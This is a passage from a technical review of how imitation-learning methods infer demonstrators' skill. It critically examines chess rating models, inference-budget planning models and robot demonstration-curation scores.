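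Both proofs assume that every demonstrator is equally likely to supply the action in any given state. If demonstrators mostly act where they are competent, even an ordinary clone can outperform all of them. Suppose Ann drives well in town and Ben drives well on the motorway, and each supplies most of the data for the roads they know. The clone then drives like Ann in town and like Ben on the motorway.

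Zhang and colleagues trained their chess models on only the moves and results of games, without the players' ratings or the quality of individual moves. They took the model trained on players rated up to 1000 and examined its play in 100 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to its lowest level. Lowering the temperature raised the share of the model's moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning from a position rose by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. One would expect this if weak players usually play reasonable moves but occasionally make blunders that differ from player to player.

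The model trained on players rated up to 1500 failed to surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy version of one rated 1500, but a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a noisy version of one rated 2000. In positions that occurred more than 100 times, moves did vary less in the archives with higher rating ceilings. But there were only three models, and the two successful ones also reached about 1500, which may have been the limit of what a network of this size could learn from lists of moves.

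Low-temperature sampling also fails when the good policy needs to be unpredictable. A poker player who always takes her most frequent action in a given situation will either always bluff there or never bluff, and her opponents will notice. ILEED is meant to recover the good policy's actual probabilities, but the ratio of the players' weights isn't enough to determine them. Suppose one player bluffs 30% of the time and another 40%, and ILEED attributes the difference to random play. The first player's weight is then twice the second's, but it could be anything from 0.4, where the good policy never bluffs, to 1, where it bluffs 30% of the time.

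## Do inferred levels match measured human skill?

ILEED, LEOS-IL and the Boltzmann model all assign each demonstrator a number. These numbers can match true skill in three ways: they can have the right values, rank the demonstrators correctly, or correctly predict what the demonstrators will do in new situations.

Researchers can check an inferred skill level directly only in simulations, as when Pan and colleagues mixed good and bad recordings in known proportions. For a real person, they have no true weight or β to compare it with. Ratings, test scores and experts' opinions use different units, so researchers can at most learn which inferred level usually goes with which rating.

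The order of skill levels is easier to check because it doesn't depend on units. LEOS-IL, for example, sometimes ranked demonstrators correctly while overestimating all their weights. But with only a few people or groups, the order can be right by luck. A random order of three groups has a one in six chance of being right.

Because of the scale ambiguity, an observer can predict Ann's choices perfectly with the wrong β. An observer can also rank people correctly by skill and still predict their choices badly. For example, the chess novice who always falls for the same trap rightly gets a lower β than somebody who never makes mistakes, but her β doesn't predict that she will fall for it again.

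Most of the evidence about people comes from chess, where players have ratings that depend on the results of their games, not on their moves. In the widely used Elo system, if two players' ratings differ by $d$ points, the stronger player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

The Elo formula for expected score is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with ratings in place of Q-values. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 1,000 points gives 99.7%. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so a rating of 2000 on one website may not indicate the same skill as 2000 on another. A chess rating also reflects the whole game, including openings and time management.

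### Five groups of chess players

Beliaev and colleagues tested ILEED on games played on the website Lichess in 2019 by people rated from about 1000 to 2000. They kept only positions in which nothing but kings and pawns remained, and divided the players by rating into five equal groups. ILEED treated each group as one demonstrator. It didn't receive the ratings, the rules of chess or any reward. These are the expertise weights it inferred:

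| Group | Lowest-rated | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest-rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise weight | 0.9207 | 0.9274 | 0.9298 | 0.9328 | 0.9329 |

ILEED ranks the five groups in the right order. A random ranking would be right once in 120 attempts, so ILEED has probably detected something related to skill. But its ratings for the top two groups differ by only 0.0001, which in its model means that the fourth group makes one more random move in 10,000 than the highest-rated group. Beliaev and colleagues give no margin of error, so the two groups can be treated as tied.

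Beliaev and colleagues argue that a few percentage points of accuracy can correspond to a large difference in rating, and that the order of the estimates matters more than their size. The first point may explain why the weights are close together, but it doesn't make the comparison between the top two groups more convincing. The range from the weakest group to the strongest is only 1.2 percentage points.

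It is also unclear what the weights measure. ILEED scores players by how closely they follow a "good policy" learned from their own moves, and in this experiment that policy was poor. Beliaev and colleagues had Stockfish evaluate the positions before and after each of the policy's moves, counting an unavoidable checkmate as a loss of 100 pawns. The policy lost 3.27 pawns per move on average, compared with 4.00 for cloning and 12.30 for random moves. The researchers roughly estimate that it blundered into an unavoidable checkmate on about 3% of moves. A group with a weight of 0.93 therefore mostly resembles a policy that strong players would easily beat.

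One possible explanation is that the weights measure how predictable a group is. Good players often agree on a move, and Zhang and colleagues found that moves varied less in groups with higher rating ceilings. If so, the ranking happens to be right for chess, but it could be wrong in a game like poker, where good players try to be unpredictable.

The grouping also made the task easier. Each group combined the moves of a fifth of the players, which is far more data than a single player would provide. Beliaev and colleagues sorted the players by rating first, so ILEED did not have to separate strong players from weak ones.

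ILEED did not always rank demonstrators correctly, even in a simulation that followed its assumptions. On the grid with obstacles, it ranked them perfectly when their weights ran from 0.05 to 0.95. When the weights had the same average but ran only from 0.15 to 0.85, the ranking loss, which is 0 for a perfect order, was 0.27. The learned policy's return was also lower, at 0.73 instead of 0.86. Beliaev and colleagues suggest that better rankings go with better policies. However, the set with the wider range also included a better demonstrator to learn from, which alone could explain the difference in return.

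### Taking the value of moves from an engine

A chess engine estimates how good each move is, so it can supply the values that ILEED lacked. It measures them in pawns for every player, which fixes the scale of the reward. An observer can then compare players' skill, provided that the players' preferences match the engine's values.

In 2009, Di Fatta, Haworth and Regan, in *Skill Rating by Bayesian Inference*, applied this idea to games between players of nearly equal rating. They skipped the first 12 moves by each side, which players may know by heart, and had an engine called Toga II evaluate its ten best moves in each later position. If move $i$ is $d_i$ pawns worse than the best move, their model assumes that

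$$P(i)\ \propto\ (d_i+0.1)^{-c}$$

At $c=0$, the player chooses among the ten moves at random, and larger values of $c$ mean better play. The right-hand side equals $e^{-c\log(d_i+0.1)}$, so $c$ is a rationality parameter for a player who measures losses on a logarithmic scale.

The logarithm makes serious blunders less surprising. A player with a $c$ of 1.07 is 13 times as likely to play the best move as one that loses a pawn, and 66 times as likely to play it as one that loses five pawns. A Boltzmann player with the same 13-to-1 ratio for the one-pawn mistake would be about 350,000 times as likely to play the best move as the five-pawn mistake. Even good players sometimes overlook the loss of a rook, which is worth about five pawns, so the logarithmic version seems more realistic.

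Di Fatta and colleagues started with a flat prior on $c$ and updated it after every move. The table shows their results for seven groups, each with about 12,000 to 32,000 positions.

| Rating | Average $c$ | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2100 | 1.066 | 1.04–1.10 |
| 2200 | 1.129 | 1.11–1.15 |
| 2300 | 1.161 | 1.14–1.18 |
| 2400 | 1.228 | 1.21–1.25 |
| 2500 | 1.272 | 1.25–1.29 |
| 2600 | 1.297 | 1.27–1.33 |
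| 2700 | 1.323 | 1.29–1.35 |

All seven groups are in the right order, which is much stronger evidence than ILEED's five. The ranges of some neighbouring groups overlap, especially at the top. The value of $c$ rises by 0.16 between 2100 and 2400 but only by 0.10 between 2400 and 2700. The engine's limited search may partly explain this. Di Fatta and colleagues had it search only ten half-moves ahead, and they doubt it could outplay the strongest players in the sample at this depth. When a grandmaster sees further than the engine, the model may count a good move as a mistake.

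They also estimated $c$ from single games between players rated about 2400. Winners averaged 1.23 and losers averaged 1.15, a value between the averages for players rated 2200 and 2300. The opponents had nearly the same rating, so the difference mostly reflects how well they played that day. Across all these players, the estimates had a standard deviation of about 0.07, much larger than the 0.026 gap between the groups rated 2600 and 2700. If estimates for stronger players vary as much, an observer would need roughly fifty games from each of two players to detect a gap of this size reliably.

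Players who drew had a slightly higher average inferred skill than winners. Di Fatta and colleagues suggest that a player who is far ahead can play safe moves and make small errors without endangering the win. If so, the engine's values differ slightly from the player's, and the model's estimate counts a sensible preference for safety as a lack of skill, as with the player who needed only a draw.

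### Matching the engine's first choice

Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, used a stronger engine, Rybka 3, and considered up to 50 moves in each position. Their model describes skill with two numbers. Sensitivity, $s$, is smaller for players who can detect smaller differences between moves. Consistency, $c$, describes how reliably players avoid the moves they recognise as worse. The model first gives each move a score that falls with its loss $\delta_i$:

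$$y_i=e^{-(\delta_i/s)^c}$$

The best move has a loss of 0 and a score of 1. If its probability is $p_0$, every other move has probability

$$p_i=p_0^{1/y_i}$$

and $p_0$ takes the value that makes all the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose a player has two moves in a level position, one of them a pawn worse than the other. With Regan and Haworth's estimates, somebody rated 2700 picks the better move 90% of the time, and somebody rated 1600 picks it 79% of the time.

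The table shows some of their results for games from 2006 to 2009. It compares the fitted model's predictions with how often players chose the engine's top move and how much they lost per move on average.

| Rating | $s$ | Engine's favourite, model | Engine's favourite, actual | Average loss, model | Average loss, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.080 | 56.2% | 56.3% | 0.056 | 0.056 |
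| 2400 | 0.100 | 52.3% | 51.8% | 0.072 | 0.074 |
| 2100 | 0.130 | 48.2% | 47.7% | 0.099 | 0.102 |
| 1900 | 0.153 | 46.5% | 45.0% | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| 1800 | 0.149 | 46.4% | 45.4% | 0.117 | 0.122 |
| 1600 | 0.168 | 44.0% | 42.9% | 0.133 | 0.137 |

The model ranks the 1800 group above the 1900 group, which reverses their ratings but is consistent with the moves in these samples. The lower-rated group chose the engine's top move slightly more often and lost slightly less per move.

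The estimates of $s$ also depend partly on the ratings. Regan and Haworth first fitted $s$ and $c$ together for each group. The values of $c$ went up and down irregularly, so they replaced them with values that changed linearly with rating and fitted $s$ again. An observer who didn't know a player's rating couldn't do this. However, even when $s$ and $c$ were both free, $s$ worsened from 0.078 at 2700 to 0.165 at 1600, with a few ties and reversals.

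Regan and Haworth fitted the model to the same games they compared it with, so its close match with the players is evidence of a good fit rather than successful prediction. The fit also depended on the method. They first tried maximum likelihood, which chooses the values of $s$ and $c$ that make the actual moves most probable, but the fitted model predicted average loss and agreement with the engine badly. With this much data, maximum likelihood should get these averages nearly right if the model is correct, so its failure suggests that the model is misspecified. They instead fitted the model by comparing it with how often players chose moves of each rank.

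A comparison across decades comes closer to a test on new people. Players rated 2500 had an $s$ of 0.091 in 1976–1979, 0.092 in 1991–1994 and 0.093 in 2006–2009, so the relation between $s$ and rating stayed almost the same even though the players were largely different. Regan and Haworth conclude that ratings have not inflated, contrary to what many chess players believe. This conclusion assumes that $s$ measures true skill, but using ratings to validate $s$ assumes that the ratings do. The data can't establish both independently, although it would be quite a coincidence if both measures had drifted by the same amount.

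Regan and Haworth fitted only group averages and left confidence intervals to later work, so their results don't show how accurately the method would rate an individual.

### Caring less or seeing less

Even in chess, where the goal seems obvious, skill and preferences are hard to separate completely. Regan and Haworth found that players lose more value per move, as measured by a chess engine, when one side is ahead. They corrected for this by measuring values on a logarithmic scale, where losing a pawn counts as log 2 (0.69) from a level position but log 3 − log 2 (0.41) when two pawns ahead.

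They had expected something like this because a player who is well ahead may not care about small differences. They also speculate that people perceive differences in value relative to the size of the advantage. The correction adjusts the reward under the first explanation and accounts for a limit on skill under the second. Both explanations predict the same moves, but a coach would want to know which is right, because only a player who fails to see the difference in value needs to practise.

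The engine's values also don't show how hard a good move is to find. One mistake may lose a pawn at once, while another loses it only after six accurate replies. Educational tests often account for this by giving each question a difficulty and each person an ability. In the Rasch model, the log-odds of a correct answer are the ability minus the difficulty. A person with ability 2 answering questions of difficulty 1 is therefore right 73% of the time, the same as a person with ability 1 answering questions of difficulty 0. If strong players' games contain harder positions, a model that uses only the size of mistakes will underestimate how much better these players are.

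### Inferring how far people plan

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, assume that a demonstrator plans with a step-by-step procedure and stops after a certain number of steps, called the inference budget. The procedure must be able to give an answer after any step, so an observer can run it once, record the answer at each step, and see which budgets best explain the demonstrator's choices.

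In one example, a person in a maze walks to an orange star when it is easy to find, but settles for a blue one when finding the orange star takes more planning. The orange star is equally far away in both cases. A Boltzmann model can't explain the difference, because the values of the two stars haven't changed. A limited planning budget explains it, in which case a hint at the start would let the person find the star they prefer.

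Jacob and colleagues tested the method on five simulated walkers that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps ahead in a maze with five exits. The method had no information about how far each walker looked ahead or the rewards at the exits. It recovered the number of steps almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the walkers' next moves. A Boltzmann model predicted 20%, and its inferred β did not differ significantly between the walkers.

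In this rare case, an observer recovered the correct skill level without knowing the reward, but the test was favourable. The walkers planned exactly as the observer assumed. The observer also knew that their choices followed the Boltzmann formula with β fixed at 1, so the scale ambiguity did not arise.

For chess, Jacob and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search as the planning procedure. It explores continuations one position at a time, concentrating on the promising ones, and the budget is the number of positions it explores. They first trained a neural network on about six million human moves to suggest moves and evaluate positions. They then fitted a range of budgets to each of three groups of Lichess players, rated 800–1000, 1400–1600 and 2000–2200.

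The inferred budget rose with rating. As with ILEED, the groups came from the ratings, and three groups would be in the right order by chance one time in six. The budget also rose when players had more time or faced stronger opponents, as expected if it measures how much they plan. However, chess websites usually pair players of similar strength, so the effect of stronger opponents may be partly due to the players' own ratings.

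Because the inferred budget rises with available time, it isn't a fixed property of a person. Somebody who plays one-minute games will seem to plan less than an equally able player in half-hour games. This resembles the problem of the grandmaster on the train, except that here the observer can see the time limit and compare games with the same limit.

Inferring skill only slightly improved predictions of moves that the method hadn't seen. The method predicted 44.17% of them when it fitted a search budget to each rating group. An alternative that varied how much players rely on their first instinct, instead of how long they search, predicted 43.77%, or about 48 fewer of the 12,040 test moves. A model that didn't search still predicted 42.06%, so most of the predictive success comes from the network.

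Jacob and colleagues also used one network to evaluate positions for all players, so their model can represent better play only as a larger budget. If strong players evaluate positions better but don't look further ahead, the model may still infer larger budgets for them.

In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied a simpler game than chess, because chess is too complex for good estimates of planning depth. Players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. The researchers fitted a search model to people's moves and found that more expert players plan further ahead. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* takes its model of an expert from these estimates, in which the average search after hours of play corresponded to looking about five moves ahead. The link between expertise and planning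 depth supports the idea that Jacob and colleagues' budgets reflect a real difference in planning, though it doesn't show that planning explains all of the difference between strong and weak chess players.

Jacob and colleagues' third test shows that skill estimates can be meaningful without improving predictions. In 948 recorded games, a speaker described one of three colours so that a listener could pick it out. A budget of 0 meant that the speaker used words literally, and a larger budget meant that the speaker considered how the listener would interpret them. When they grouped rounds by difficulty, Jacob and colleagues inferred larger budgets only for the hardest rounds, which makes sense. But the model that inferred budgets identified the right colour 82.7% of the time, compared with 83.5% for a model that inferred β and 83.3% for one that took every word literally.

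They also grouped pairs of players by how often each pair won, and inferred that the weakest speakers used words only literally. Win rate is a weaker check on the inferred budgets than a chess rating, because it came from the same games as the budgets and depended on the listener as well as the speaker. A chess rating mostly reflects other games.

### Noise that looks like a preference

Chess players mostly want to win, but when people's aims are unknown, scores on a skill test can appear to match an inferred preference even though the two are unrelated.

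Suppose a researcher offers people a gamble with an equal chance of £10 or nothing. In five questions, the alternative is a certain £1, £2, £3, £4 or £6. Nobody minds risk, so a careful participant takes the gamble four times, whenever the certain amount is less than £5. A participant who answers at random takes it two and a half times on average. If the researcher measures willingness to take risks by counting gambles, without allowing for errors, the random participant seems more averse to risk. The researcher may then wrongly conclude that people who do well on a reasoning test are more willing to take risks.

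Now suppose the certain amounts are £4, £6, £7, £8 and £9. The careful participant takes the gamble only once, while the random one still takes it two and a half times on average. People who score well on the same reasoning test now seem more cautious. Using both lists would reveal the problem, because the random participant takes half of the gambles in each.

A model with a separate β for each person would avoid this mistake, as long as the questions were varied enough. It would give the random participant a β near 0 and leave their attitude to risk uncertain. A model with one β for everyone would instead learn a false preference from its least skilled demonstrators.

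### Experts' labels for robot demonstrations

Robot demonstrators have no equivalent of a chess rating, so researchers compare inferred quality with labels from experts. Many of the methods they test are reward-free and score each demonstration rather than each demonstrator.

Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, score demonstrations by mutual information, which measures how much the state reveals about the action:

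$$I(S;A)=H(A)-H(A\mid S)$$

The first term is the entropy of the actions across the dataset, and the second is the entropy that remains once the state is known. Good data should contain varied actions that are predictable from the state.

Suppose Ann needs bread on half of all mornings, and takes route B when she needs it and route A when she doesn't. The mutual information between her need for bread and her route is one bit, the highest possible with two routes. If she chose at random, it would be zero. It would also be zero if she always took A, even if she never wanted bread and A was always the right choice. If she took A whenever she needed bread and B whenever she didn't, it would again be one bit. Mutual information is high when choices respond consistently to the situation, but it can't distinguish Ann from someone who always makes the opposite choice.

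Hejna and colleagues compress the states and actions with neural networks, estimate how much each recorded moment contributes to the mutual information, and average these contributions over each demonstration to get its score. The score depends on the rest of the dataset, so somebody who consistently did the opposite of everyone else would score badly. They also assume that every demonstration completes the task, which rules out most cases where someone consistently does the wrong thing.

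One study scored demonstrations by mutual information, discarded the lowest-scoring ones, and checked the average label of those that remained. In some datasets, the labels described the operator, so a poor attempt by a good operator still counted as good. In another, operators made mistakes on purpose in half of the demonstrations. The hardest test used recordings from members of the public, each with its own expert label. Mutual information was the most consistent score on that test, while most of the alternatives were barely better than discarding demonstrations at random.

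Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, compared this score with CUPID and a score of their own. CUPID runs a learned policy and estimates how much each demonstration contributed to its success. Their own score is meant to detect jerky movements from the frequencies in the robot arm's path. They used two datasets in which experts had labelled operators 1 for worse, 2 for okay and 3 for better. The table gives the average label of the demonstrations that remain after discarding half. Discarding at random gives 1.99, and discarding with perfect knowledge of the labels gives 2.67.

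| Operators | Task | Mutual information | CUPID | Frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six of mixed experience | Moving a can | 2.37 | 2.32 | 2.53 |
| Six of mixed experience | Fitting a nut | 2.34 | 2.30 | 2.47 |
| Fifteen non-experts | Moving a can | 2.57 | 2.53 | 2.67 |
| Fifteen non-experts | Fitting a nut | 2.48 | 2.50 | 2.64 |

Mutual information achieves 51% to 85% of the possible improvement, and the frequency score achieves 71% to 100%. This is good agreement on quality ranking for a method that doesn't use the labels or the task's reward.

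But the frequency score may not measure smoothness. Sojib and colleagues add up the power at all frequencies. By Parseval's theorem, this total depends only on the recorded positions and how many there are, not on their order. Shuffling the positions would make a smooth path jerky without changing its score. A longer demonstration that covers the same space gets a worse score, so the method may work mainly because less skilled operators take longer. Duration can be a useful sign of skill, but relying on it would penalise careful operators who work slowly.

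Some serious mistakes don't change how long a demonstration takes. Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, simulated a robot arm carrying an object to a goal and deliberately spoiled 40% of the demonstrations. In one test, the faults were small disturbances, such as shaking or stopping early. In the other, the gripper opened too soon and dropped the object. Bedi then measured the probability that each score ranked a good demonstration above a spoiled one, where chance is 50%. The table also shows how often a policy succeeded when trained to imitate only the demonstrations selected using each score.

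| Score | Ranks correctly, disturbances | Policy succeeds | Ranks correctly, dropped object | Policy succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual action statistics | 97% | 71% | 54% | 35% |
| Distance from similar demonstrations | 87% | – | 86% | 48% |
| Agreement with the average path | 53% | – | 76% | 37% |
| Duration | 63% | 57% | 50% | 39% |
| Smoothness | 48% | 70% | 24% | 27% |
| Variety of actions | 0% | 41% | 47% | 31% |
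| No filtering | – | 55% | – | 36% |
| Perfect filtering | – | 72% | – | 63% |

The score that best detected small disturbances was almost useless for detecting dropped objects. Only the two scores based on where the arm went, and not just on how it moved, detected most of the drops. Bedi chose the faults partly to bring out this contrast and used a simple simulator, so the figures are weak evidence of how common each kind of mistake is among real operators.

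Finding bad demonstrations didn't always improve the policy. Agreement with the average path ranked 76% of pairs correctly in the second test, but the resulting policy was hardly better than one trained on everything. Bedi suggests that the policy's performance depends on which bad demonstrations a score removes and which good ones it discards by mistake. The policy results are less certain than the rankings because they come from only three training runs. With small disturbances, for example, smoothness ranked demonstrations no better than chance, yet filtering by it produced a policy that did almost as well as one from perfect filtering.

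Hejna and colleagues also found that removing low-scoring demonstrations can make a policy worse. When a real robot had to put a pen in a cup, a policy trained on every demonstration did slightly better than one trained on the highest-scoring half. That half still produced a much better policy than a random half did, so the scores did help identify useful data, but the low-scoring demonstrations were useful too.

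A score with a result far below 50% in Bedi's table still contains information. The action-variety score ranked every spoiled demonstration above every good one in the first test, because shaking makes actions more varied and more variety earns a higher score. Reversing the score would have ranked every pair correctly. Bedi describes the dropped objects as invisible to scores based only on actions, but reversing the smoothness score would have ranked 76% of the dropped-object pairs correctly. However, an analyst without labels would not know to reverse the smoothness score, and reversing it would be a mistake on a dataset where the worst operators were the jerkiest.
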